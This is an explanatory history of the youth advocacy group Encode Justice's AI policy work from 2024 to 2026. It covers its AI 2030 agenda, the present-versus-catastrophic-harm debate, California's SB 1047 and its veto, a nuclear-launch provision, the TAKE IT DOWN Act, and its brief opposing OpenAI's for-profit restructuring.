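Encode Justice released its broader agenda, *AI 2030* (Revanur, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), on May 16, 2024, shortly before governments met in Seoul for an AI summit. The agenda makes 22 demands of governments and companies. Its five authors were between 19 and 22 years old. The table below sorts the demands by the harm they mainly address, though some placements are debatable.

| Main purpose | Demands |
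|---|---|
| Present harms (13) | Disclose AI in political ads; limit deepfakes; protect free speech and anonymity; label AI outputs; tell people when they are talking to a machine; let users opt out of embedded AI; give users control of their data; teach AI literacy; fund defenses against deception; require impact assessments and audits of systems that affect rights; provide redress; fund research on bias; spread benefits and reduce environmental harm |
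| Catastrophic risks (2) | Create a global authority to limit dangerous capabilities and monitor large-scale computing; pass national rules that track the training of large models, require evaluations of the most advanced ones and make negligent developers liable |
| Both (5) | Monitor systems in use and suspend harmful ones; fund AI that enhances human abilities instead of replacing them; ban fully autonomous offensive weapons; invest in AI for peacekeeping; create a global research institute for AI safety |
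| Economic change, much of it still to come (2) | Create a global retraining fund; consider measures such as a universal basic income |

By this count, present harms still dominated the agenda, but the count understates how much weight the authors gave to catastrophic risk. Revanur told Semafor that the global body was "one of the central calls of the entire statement", and she expected it to take years. Adam Billen, a co-author, said the demands closest to success were labels on AI-generated content and rules for political ads. Another co-author, Luke Drago, saw a diplomatic advantage in the catastrophic risks. In South China Morning Post's *Student AI activists at Encode Justice release 22 goals for 2030*, he said both the United States and China had been open to talking about them.

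AI 2030 dropped one of the group's earlier demands, a federal ban on government use of facial recognition. It still described wrongful arrests of Black people and still argued that an unbiased system could do harm if the police used it to repeat old patterns of overpolicing. But it called for assessments, audits, monitoring and redress, which would let the technology stay in use if it passed. The only technology it sought to prohibit outright was autonomous weapons. The group may have judged that it would lose signatures in other countries if it called for a ban on facial recognition.

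The signatures are some of the best evidence that people in both camps were willing to sign alongside Encode Justice. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent computer scientists who warn about catastrophic risk, signed. So did Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, and Maya Wiley, who ran the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, one of the groups that had pressed California for stricter rules on bail algorithms. *AI 2030* had more than 300 signatories about a day after the launch, according to a forum post with the same title.

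Still, signing takes little effort, and a person can sign a list of 22 demands because of a few of them. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, told the South China Morning Post that she liked the agenda's "comprehensive approach". Neil Zhu Xiaohu, who founded a Chinese center for safe artificial general intelligence, said one of his reasons was that "young people should be heard", which endorses the authors more than any particular demand.

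### Is the choice between present and future harms false?

Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute told Congress to reject a "false choice" between documented harms and catastrophic threats. They argued that biased algorithms, disinformation and job losses are already here, and that reports about weapons and the prospect of AI that surpasses people at most tasks make far larger harms plausible enough to act on now. They also argued that regulating AI is "not zero-sum" because effective rules can reduce both kinds of harm, so Congress can legislate without first deciding which kind matters more.

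Most of the dispute is over the third premise, which could mean either that some laws help with both problems or that work on one takes nothing away from work on the other. The licensing scheme is an argument for the first claim, but the two groups offered no argument for the second.

Independent testing before release is a good case for checking the first meaning. Evaluators need access to the system, independence from its developer, and a regulator that can act on their findings, whether they are looking for discrimination or for help with weapons. A single law could provide all three, so the measure serves both aims.

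The tests would have little in common, however. Evaluators look for discrimination in a hiring program by comparing its decisions about different groups of applicants, and the results may depend on how a particular employer uses the program. Specialists test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon by questioning it and judging whether its answers would be useful. Few people are qualified to do both, so an agency with a fixed budget would still have to decide how many of each kind of evaluator to hire.

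Other measures serve only one aim. Revanur and colleagues wanted a global authority to monitor the movement of large-scale computing hardware. This could help governments identify who can train the most capable models, because training them takes enormous computing power. It would not help a defendant with an unfair bail score, because an official can often work out such a score on paper. A right to redress could help that defendant but could not undo a catastrophe.

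Another youth group, Fidutam, tried to avoid the choice by putting present harms first. In *AI Insight Forum Statement*, Bell told senators that addressing current problems "will feed into a long-term safety agenda". In AlgorithmWatch's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp describe one way this might happen: human rights violations weaken democracies, which then struggle to cooperate, and governments that can't cooperate can't respond to threats to civilization. They admit that more empirical research is needed on their wider claim that longtermists neglect complicated causal chains like this one. Even if the chain is real, addressing present harms would be a slow way to deal with a model that could help someone build a weapon next year.

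### The distraction objection

Critics of the March 2023 pause letter thought talk of catastrophe would draw attention away from people AI was already harming. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, said the letter's focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now." In the AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause on training*, she pointed to problems the letter had missed, including the likely dominance of Google and Microsoft and the threat to creative workers' jobs.

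Some critics also objected to who was defining the risks. Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* (2023) announced a letter from 16 female and nonbinary experts, many from the Global South, who complained that technology executives and their public relations departments had long defined them in the media.

In late May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk from AI. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which promotes ethical AI development, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm." According to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*, DAIR also argued that AI's harms result from the actions of the people and corporations that deploy it. If so, warnings about what AI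 might do on its own distract from those responsible now.

Executives also had a reason to welcome the subject. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp point out that warning about extinction costs a company nothing in the near term. The company keeps making profits if AI stays under control, and profits no longer matter if it doesn't. But a rule against discriminatory software can cost the company money as soon as it takes effect.

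Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that this happened in Europe. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning and, seconds later, praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Within months, he writes, she was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

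These critics argue that if legislators spend their limited time on a danger that only the companies seem to understand, they may come to rely on those companies for advice and accept promises about the future instead of imposing duties now. That could happen even if the danger is real, so evidence about weapons or loss of control doesn't answer the objection.

The European case is weak evidence of causation, though. Kayser-Bril shows that one event followed another, but von der Leyen could have had other reasons for wanting a lighter law, such as helping European firms compete. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives planned the strategy together and thinks they more likely noticed how well the message worked. The argument about profits also applies only to some remedies, such as voluntary promises, because a license that a regulator can refuse threatens a company's income immediately.

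Encode's best answer to the charge that talk of catastrophe serves the companies was that it wanted binding rules. It had asked Congress for a license that developers could be denied and a process that industry did not dominate. In June 2024 Revanur wrote in TIME that people in power "won't voluntarily change course." She cited reports that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute access to their latest models before release, despite their public promises. Encode's support for binding rules largely answers the charge, at least for Encode, but it doesn't address Myers West's point about market power, because large companies can afford a licensing process that might keep out a small rival.

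Shortly before the joint letter, established rights groups had taken a different position on how legislators should spend their time. On October 17, 2023, the Brennan Center for Justice, the Center for Democracy and Technology and more than 80 other groups asked Congress to focus on the current impacts of AI, according to TechEquity's *To Congress* (2023). The signers, whose letter appears in Human Rights Watch's *US Congress Must Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2023), were especially concerned about marginalized communities.

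On November 10, 16 days after the joint letter, Encode Justice joined 18 other organizations in a letter thanking Vice President Harris for "shifting public attention to these immediate harms". The Tech Oversight Project (2023), which organized the letter, criticized "industry-led talking points" in its announcement, saying they obscure what people are going through now. The letter also welcomed the government's new AI Safety Institute, so signing both letters was consistent. But Encode Justice had now helped direct attention toward catastrophe and praised a politician for directing it toward immediate harms. This shows that groups focused on present harms still accepted Encode Justice as a partner, and that it had not decided which cause should come first when the two compete.

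### Has concern about one risk crowded out the other?

The best direct evidence comes from survey experiments in Hoes and Gilardi's 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. More than 10,000 participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of immediate harms or a benefit. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This is evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry to divide. It is much weaker evidence on whether the two concerns compete for legislators' time and foundations' grants, which are limited.

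Advocacy groups' behavior also suggests that the two concerns can coexist. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had signed the November 2023 letter to Harris. Public Citizen's *Congressional Open Letter* (2026), which was on the group's website in July 2026, urged Congress to adopt safeguards for frontier AI and cited real security incidents involving AI. The original objection was partly that such dangers were hypothetical, which is less persuasive once incidents have happened. Encode has kept signing letters about present concerns. It signed an undated letter on workers and AI, published by the Economic Policy Institute, with labor unions, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the frontier safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

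However, working on a bill can take a year of staff time, far more than the afternoon needed to sign a statement. Crowding out is therefore more likely to appear in a group's campaigns than in what it signs. Encode Justice dropped its demand for a ban on facial recognition, which is one possible example.

### Members and chapters after the change

Interviews and profiles from this period don't mention any dissent or departure over the new agenda. That is weak evidence of agreement, since reporters spoke mainly to Revanur and other leaders. The leadership did change. AI 2030 has five authors, and they don't include Damilola Awofisayo, Adrian Klaits or Mrudula Rapaka, who all held senior roles in 2021. But students graduate and move on, so their absence doesn't imply a quarrel.

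Local chapters could also continue the older work. When EFF interviewed the leader of the North Carolina chapter, the national group was already describing loss of human control as a risk, but the chapter was still collecting students' accounts of surveillance in schools. It had lobbied the Cary city council to adopt an ACLU model bill on police surveillance, and it planned to join a national campaign on facial recognition and start a local one on the surveillance of immigrants.

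## 2024: a frontier safety bill, a nuclear launch rule and a deepfake bill

By early 2024, Encode Justice had signed letters supporting both algorithmic justice and frontier AI safety. SB 1047, the California bill it sponsored that year, dealt only with catastrophic risks. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February. By its first hearing, on April 2, Encode Justice was one of three sponsors, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The others were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the group that published the extinction statement, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power.

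### What SB 1047 required

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that reached the governor covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations (individual arithmetic steps) and that computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) became the developer of a new covered model if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

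Wiener told the Senate committee that the largest models so far had probably used about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold. In April a lawyer for Chamber of Progress, an industry group, warned that the threshold would cover new companies within a couple of years as technology advanced. A $100 million training-cost test, added later, answered part of this objection. Because a model then had to meet both tests, cheaper computing could have taken some models outside the bill. If prices halved, for example, a developer could train a $120 million model for $60 million, and the bill would not cover it.

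The central term was "critical harm". It covered four kinds of harm that a model might cause or materially enable:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as the power grid
- mass casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it
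- other grave harms to public safety of similar severity

The bill did not cover harm caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It would therefore have covered a chatbot's bomb-making instructions, one of the examples that worried Revanur in 2023, only if they went beyond public sources.

The developer's duties followed the life of the model:

1. Before training, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the tests for critical harm and the conditions for a shutdown. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full one on request.
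2. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and add safeguards.
3. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model.
4. After release, the developer had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours and file a yearly statement of compliance signed by a senior executive. Starting in 2026, it also had to hire an outside auditor every year.

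The shutdown duty covered training and any copies the developer controlled. A developer that had published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, did not have to be able to shut down other people's copies.

Employees could take concerns to the attorney general or the state labor commissioner, and the developer could not stop them or retaliate. This protection also covered contractors and unpaid safety advisers. It applied even when a model broke no law or was too small to be covered by the rest of the bill, if the employee had reasonable cause to believe the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

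Enforcement fell mainly to the attorney general, who could sue for damages and court orders. Developers could be fined for safety violations only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A first violation carried a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and later violations up to 30%. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximum fines would be $20 million and then $60 million. These fines are small next to the $500 million in damage the bill was meant to prevent, so the risk of having to pay damages was probably the greater deterrent.

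The bill held developers to a standard of "reasonable care". A court would consider the quality of the safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how the protocol compared with those of similar companies. The April draft was stricter in form, requiring developers who wanted an exemption from many of the duties to certify, under penalty of perjury, that they could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities.

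Neither version required a license like the one Encode Justice had asked Congress for the previous October. Under SB 1047, developers would judge for themselves whether a model was safe to release and be held responsible later if they had been careless. Wiener stressed this difference to senators who worried that the state lacked the expertise to regulate AI. Encode Justice had accepted a much weaker rule, but one with a real chance of becoming law.

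### Why a biased algorithm fell outside the bill

SB 1047 would not have applied to a bail algorithm like those in Encode's first campaign, both because the algorithm needs almost no computing power and because an unfair detention falls far short of a critical harm. Even a covered model that rejected job applicants because of their race would not have violated the bill's safety rules, and those rules placed no duties on the employer using it.

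A separate bill, AB 2930 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, addressed these problems. It would have required both developers and users of automated decision tools to assess the tools' impact every year. It would also have required that people be told when such a tool was helping to make an important decision about them. The bill was much closer to Encode's original cause than SB 1047 was, and it failed at the end of the 2024 session.

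At the April hearing, Senator María Elena Durazo asked Wiener to be far more deliberate about equity. She said she was impressed that the first witness, Revanur, had spoken about it, and pointed out that millions of Californians still had no internet connection. Wiener cited Bauer-Kahan's bill on algorithmic discrimination, then listed parts of his own bill that he thought would level the playing field, including whistleblower protection, a public computing cluster called CalCompute and a ban on price discrimination by large cloud companies. The exchange appears in *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), a transcript from the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters.

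The final text left out the pricing rules, and the CalCompute section would have taken effect only if the Legislature later voted money for it. Even then, it provided only for a group to draw up a plan. The pricing rules were the part of the bill closest to the AI Now Institute's complaint that the pause letter had ignored the dominance of a few large companies. Economic Security California Action had defended them by arguing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both cloud computing and large models.

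### Encode's case for the bill

Revanur testified twice for SB 1047, as CalMatters' *Sneha Revanur* records. Each side could bring two main witnesses, with two minutes each, so she gave half of the supporters' formal testimony at both hearings. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund gave the other half in April, and Economic Security California Action did in June.

In April she told senators that society had failed to control social media and that she had seen her peers "grow addicted to screens and be nudged to suicide." She then described two new OpenAI products, one that made realistic video and one that imitated voices. The bill did not regulate fake video or cloned voices, so these examples were poor arguments for it, though they vividly showed the technology's progress. Nathan Calvin, then at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and later Encode's general counsel, made arguments that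 matched the bill's text, warning of attacks on infrastructure and new biological weapons. He also cited the support of Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field.

Revanur's June testimony suited the bill better. According to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), she argued that companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves when safety cut into profits, and that they had already promised to do much of what the bill required. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, had indeed promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their systems internally and externally before release. A law would bind a company that later abandoned its promise, as well as competitors that had promised nothing.

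In August nine California Democrats in the U.S. House, including Nancy Pelosi, came out against SB 1047. Gandhi, Encode Justice's vice president of political affairs, replied on the campaign's website in *Setting the Record Straight*. He rejected the choice between short-term and long-term risks and called for a "both/and" approach. He agreed that deepfakes and misinformation needed regulation and conceded that the bill did not address them. He said the group was still working on pornographic deepfakes, civil liberties violations and the use of AI in warfare.

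His answer on open-source AI, models whose weights anyone can download and change, was only partly convincing. The House Science Committee Democrats had warned Robert Rivas, the speaker of the Assembly, that the bill would push developers to keep their most capable models closed. Gandhi pointed out that the shutdown rule covered only the developer's own copies and that anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning took over responsibility for the result. But the original developer's tests had to account for changes that others might make after release, including the removal of safeguards. A company can prevent many such changes by keeping its weights private, so the bill did give developers some reason to keep models closed.

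Gandhi also overstated the evidence of danger, writing that AI systems had "already provided practical assistance with acquiring biological weapons". But Economic Security California Action's witness had told the Assembly committee in June that current models did not pose the risks the bill addressed, though the next generation might. Wiener had likewise said that safety tests showed warning signs but no hazardous capabilities yet. The best argument for the bill was that developers should test for dangerous capabilities before models have them, and that argument didn't depend on current models being dangerous.

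He also reminded the House members that Congress could override a state law if it wrote a better one. Encode spent much of 2025 fighting attempts to override state laws without replacing them.

### What Encode added, and who followed

Opponents called the bill a response to science fiction. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor, told KQED that it would make startups hire lawyers to guard against "purely hypothetical risks". Some of the bill's supporters encouraged this view. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) twice quoted AI company employees' warning about "human extinction", the second time to describe what the bill would guard against.

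Encode Justice gave legislators reasons to support the bill even if they didn't believe AI could cause human extinction. Its leader could speak as a 19-year-old whose generation had grown up with the effects of unregulated social media. But Wiener made the comparison with social media himself at both hearings, and Economic Security California Action also made a case that didn't depend on extinction risk. That organization's director said in a press release from Wiener's office that it was "long past due" to hold Big Tech accountable for its power.

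The transcripts contain better evidence of what Revanur added, because two senators responded directly to her testimony. One response was Durazo's question about equity. The other came from Roger Niello, a Republican who said he could not yet support the bill and doubted that one state could prevent the harms. He recalled Revanur's line that all eyes were on California, attributing it only to a witness, and said a California law might therefore guide others. "And that's why I'm not going to vote no," he said. He had earlier said he respected the effort, so her testimony may only have given him a reason for a decision he had already made. The committee approved the bill with no votes against it.

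Encode Justice's older allies did not join it in supporting the bill, at least at first. The Senate analysis listed 38 supporters besides the three sponsors. Most were safety organizations, student groups working on AI alignment, and startups. The others included an ironworkers' council and a California branch of Indivisible, a progressive political network. The list did not include the ACLU or the Algorithmic Justice League, which had both worked with Encode Justice, or any other well-known algorithmic-justice group.

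The coalition was somewhat broader by June, when the Service Employees International Union spoke in favor of the bill. EFF's representative offered support if Wiener amended it, which seemed to surprise the hearing's chair, Bauer-Kahan, who said, "Threw me off there, EFF." No other group from Encode's earlier circle came as close to joining the coalition at either hearing.

Bauer-Kahan's role suggests that supporting both kinds of law was politically possible. She wrote the algorithmic discrimination bill, and her committee's analysis called SB 1047's main requirements "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect from the industry. Algorithmic-justice groups could also have supported both, but many were probably spending their limited time on bills like hers, and SB 1047 offered them little.

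### The veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate gave it final approval 30–9 the next day, according to the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In a joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, 2024), the three sponsors called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world and promised to keep working on legislation.

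In his veto message, Newsom argued that the bill regulated models by size and cost even though smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system made critical decisions, handled sensitive data or operated in a high-risk setting. The second objection resembles the algorithmic-justice preference for regulating particular uses of AI. Industry groups had made a similar argument. In April, for example, Chamber of Progress told senators that the state should regulate harmful applications and leave model developers alone.

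Regulating uses suits a hiring program, because the employer is known and the harm occurs in the hiring process. But it works badly for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because a person misusing the model would ignore requirements such as impact assessments. The developer may be the only party able to prevent that harm, and a law about approved uses would not require it to do so. Newsom's point about small models was stronger, because size is an imperfect measure of danger, though a bill that covered every model would have burdened startups in the way its critics feared.

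Encode and Economic Security California Action also co-sponsored a successor bill, SB 53, in 2025, this time with the Secure AI Project, according to Encode's announcement.

### Human control of nuclear launch

Encode's work in Washington is harder to trace because Congress has no equivalent of California's outside sponsor, so bill records don't show which groups helped with a provision. Gandhi's comment about AI in warfare suggests that Encode was working on the subject while Congress was considering the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, but the comment is Encode's own description of its work.

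President Joe Biden signed that act in December 2024. One provision makes it U.S. policy that the use of AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. The policy covers the functioning of weapons systems, the checks that confirm an order comes from the command authorities, and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. An automated system that launched a nuclear missile by itself would violate this policy.

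The provision is a statement of policy, with no penalties or inspections. It also allows AI in the steps before a decision. Software could still analyze satellite data and warn of an incoming attack, and a president with only minutes to respond might believe a false alarm. Revanur's original worry was similar, that people would defer to unreliable bail scores. Requiring a human to make the decision doesn't solve that problem if the human has no time or means to check the software's output.

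Others had the idea before Encode. The Defense Department had already committed in 2022 to keeping a human involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. In April 2023, lawmakers including Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill to deny federal funds for any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, days before Encode announced its pivot in the youth letter. Encode may have helped persuade lawmakers to include the later, softer language, but only those lawmakers or their staff could confirm it.

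### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act deals with a harm that was already common in schools, where students were using cheap apps to turn ordinary photographs of classmates, mostly girls, into realistic nude images. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill in June 2024, and President Donald Trump signed it in May 2025.

The first part of the law makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether the images are real or made with AI. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm and that the image was not a matter of public concern. The maximum prison sentence is two years, or three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish such images is also a crime.

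The second part applies to websites and apps that host users' content. A victim, or someone acting for the victim, can send a signed request that identifies the image and states in good faith that it was published without consent. The platform must remove it within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty, and platforms had until May 2026 to set up a process for requests.

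Encode Justice had called for limits on deepfakes in AI 2030, a month before the bill appeared, and Gandhi listed pornographic deepfakes among the group's issues that August. But the law is weak evidence of Encode's influence, because it had many other supporters and almost no opposition in Congress. Teenage victims and their families campaigned for it, large technology companies endorsed it, and Melania Trump took it up as first lady. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2.

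The most serious objections came from civil-liberties groups, including EFF and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They accepted that the images do harm but thought the removal process would also remove lawful speech. A small platform can't investigate every complaint in 48 hours, so its safest choice is to delete whatever is reported. The law shields platforms that remove material in good faith, even if it turns out to be lawful, but can punish them for leaving up an image they should have removed. It has no specific penalty for knowingly false requests, and users whose posts are removed have no guaranteed way to appeal.

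EFF also warned that the law did not clearly exempt private encrypted messages, which might push services to scan them or abandon encryption. That would create the kind of surveillance that Encode Justice had campaigned against in its early years. Others feared political abuse, and Trump gave them grounds in March 2025 when he told Congress that he planned to use the law for himself, claiming that nobody was treated worse online. Even the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which had campaigned for years to make publishing such images a crime, opposed the removal provision as written.

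Supporters replied that victims could not wait for a court. An image can spread through a school in an afternoon, and before the law passed, a teenager often had to plead with one company after another to take it down. Supporters also said that the signature and the good-faith statement protected against abuse, and that the law covered only intimate images published without consent.

The argument for speed is convincing, but it doesn't justify leaving out an appeal. Since 1998, American copyright law has used a similar system of removal requests that lets users contest a removal and makes people who knowingly misrepresent a claim liable for damages. Congress could have added both safeguards without delaying removal for any victim, since an appeal can happen after the image comes down.

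## December 2024 to 2026: intervening in the OpenAI restructuring

Three months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have placed new legal duties on AI developers, Encode went to court to defend a duty that OpenAI already had.

### OpenAI's structure and the 2024 plan

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and hire staff. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment, and any profit above that cap would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the whole group.

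OpenAI's board members had a duty to its mission, not to investors. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Supreme Court of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, ruled that people who control a charitable corporation have a special duty to advance its goals and protect its assets. OpenAI's directors could pursue revenue only to serve the mission, and a state attorney general could sue them if they neglected it.

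In late December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. The PBC would run and control OpenAI's business. The nonprofit would own shares in it and do charitable work in areas such as health care and education. OpenAI said it needed a more conventional structure to raise the very large sums it was seeking.

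Under Delaware law, a PBC's directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the public benefit and the interests of other people the company affects. They owe no duty to the public, and only stockholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balancing requirement.

Suppose OpenAI's safety staff wanted six more months to test a finished model, and the delay would cost investors $2 billion. A charity's directors could consider that loss only if it would hurt the mission, but a public benefit corporation's directors would have to consider it for the investors' own sake. They could then lawfully approve or refuse the delay.

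### The arguments in Encode's brief

Encode's amicus brief of December 27, 2024 supported only the part of Musk's motion that asked the judge to stop the restructuring. It took no position on Musk's accusation, reported in Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, that OpenAI and Microsoft violated antitrust law by discouraging investors from funding competitors.

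A judge deciding on a preliminary injunction considers how likely the plaintiff is to win, whether he would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, how the hardships to each side compare, and what the public interest requires. Encode addressed the public interest. As evidence of public concern, it cited a late-2023 Pew survey in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 10% were more excited than concerned. The survey did not show that a nonprofit would make AI safer, so the case for an injunction depended on what the public would lose if OpenAI changed its structure.

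The restructuring was likely to end a promise in OpenAI's charter, its public statement of principles. OpenAI had promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" another safety-conscious project that shared its values if that project came close to building AGI first. The promise was meant to avoid a race that left no time for precautions. Encode asked how a company that had to seek a return for investors could legally help a competitor win.

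A PBC's directors might be able to defend such a decision as part of their duty to balance competing interests, though investors would have strong reason to fight it. The argument's bigger weakness is that the promise was already vague. OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious and close to AGI. The charter suggests acting when the rival has a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but nobody can measure that. A nonprofit board could also find reasons to keep competing.

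Encode based its next argument on an October 2022 text message from Altman, which OpenAI had recently published in its dispute with Musk. Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety." Under the 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have become a stockholder without control, and its board would have lost this power over investors' stakes.

The message is good evidence of how Altman understood the structure, but the board's actual power would depend on the subsidiary's agreements with investors. The board might also have found it very hard to cancel billions of dollars in equity, since it had struggled even to fire a chief executive. When it fired Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

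Encode's last argument was that control over AGI was a charitable asset and that no sum of money could compensate the nonprofit for giving it up. Encode reached this conclusion by taking OpenAI's claims about AGI literally. OpenAI had told investors that it was hard to know what role money would play once AGI existed, and Altman had said that AGI would be built only once.

This argument was awkward for OpenAI, which would have had to play down its own claims about AGI to answer it. But to anyone who already doubted those claims, control of OpenAI was a valuable asset that the nonprofit could sell for a fair price. The argument also rules out too much, because it would forbid a sale even if the nonprofit could do more for safety with the proceeds than by keeping control.

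Hinton and Russell endorsed the brief in Encode's press release. Hinton's argument was simpler and did not depend on AGI ever being developed. He said that OpenAI had received tax and other benefits as a nonprofit, and that letting it abandon its promises when they became inconvenient would send a bad message to others.

### Why the judge refused the injunction

At a hearing on February 4, 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers called Musk's claim that he would suffer irreparable harm a "stretch" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2025, *Elon Musk says he will be irreparably harmed if OpenAI isn't stopped*). She denied the injunction on March 4.

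Fortune (2025) reported that the case would depend on whether Musk's donations, then estimated at about $45 million, had created a charitable trust, a binding arrangement to use the money only for an agreed purpose. No contract or gift agreement set such terms. According to Courthouse News, the judge called the question a "toss-up". She rejected OpenAI's claim that there was "no evidence" of conditions, but found the founders' emails too weak to meet the high burden for an injunction.

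The judge came close to Encode's view on the public interest. According to Local News Matters, she agreed that "significant and irreparable harm" occurs when a nonprofit uses the public's money to fund its conversion into a for-profit company. She offered to hold a trial on that claim in the fall.

Commentators disagreed about how much this meant. In *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision*, Lovely took the judge to be saying that an injunction would have been justified if Musk had clearly had standing, the legal right to bring the claim. Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor, was more cautious, saying in NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025) that the plan might well have a serious flaw but that the judge needed more evidence. The forum post *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction* points out that the judge's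 encouraging comments concerned only one of Musk's many claims, breach of charitable trust.

It is hard to tell whether Encode's brief influenced the judge. She had also accepted a brief from Delaware's attorney general, according to *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*, and Musk's lawyers had their own reasons to stress the public interest. A commenter in the forum thread *Christ, why isn't OpenPhil taking any action* expected the court to reject or ignore a similar brief from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, because it would add little to Musk's case. The judge accepted Encode's brief, but it could hardly have changed the result because Encode had no evidence of what Musk and OpenAI's founders had agreed. Former OpenAI employees knew more about the company's promises, but she rejected their later brief.

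### From the court to the attorneys general

Musk's doubtful standing made the attorneys general of California and Delaware more important. They enforce charity law on the public's behalf, so they didn't need to prove that a donor had attached conditions to a gift. Both offices were already reviewing OpenAI's plan.

In April 2025 a campaign called Not For Private Gain published an open letter calling for OpenAI's nonprofit to keep control of the company. The signers included former OpenAI employees, Hinton, Russell, and the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart. Michael Page, a former OpenAI employee and litigator who worked on the letter, named Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) among the groups involved. His account appears in *OpenAI #15*, a post by the blogger thezvi, who is harshly critical of the company. Tyler Whitmer, the lawyer who signed Encode's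 amicus brief, founded LASST.

Also in April, a separate coalition of more than 50 nonprofits, foundations and labor groups, led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity, petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate. Bonta had co-authored the bail law that Encode's founders campaigned against in 2020.

The San Francisco Foundation, a Bay Area grantmaker, cared about control but paid more attention than Encode to the nonprofit's wealth. According to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025), the foundation wanted independent oversight of the charitable assets and asked how much equity the nonprofit would receive. Judith Bell, its chief impact officer, said the public owned those assets. A labor union or housing charity could share this complaint about public money without having any view on AGI.

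Other groups came from consumer and corporate-accountability work. Public Citizen had been urging Bonta to act since early 2024. Ekō, which campaigns against corporate abuses, ran a petition. The Tech Oversight Project helped publish The OpenAI Files, a 50-page report on the company's history. The best-known algorithmic-justice groups, such as the Algorithmic Justice League, don't seem to have played a leading part.

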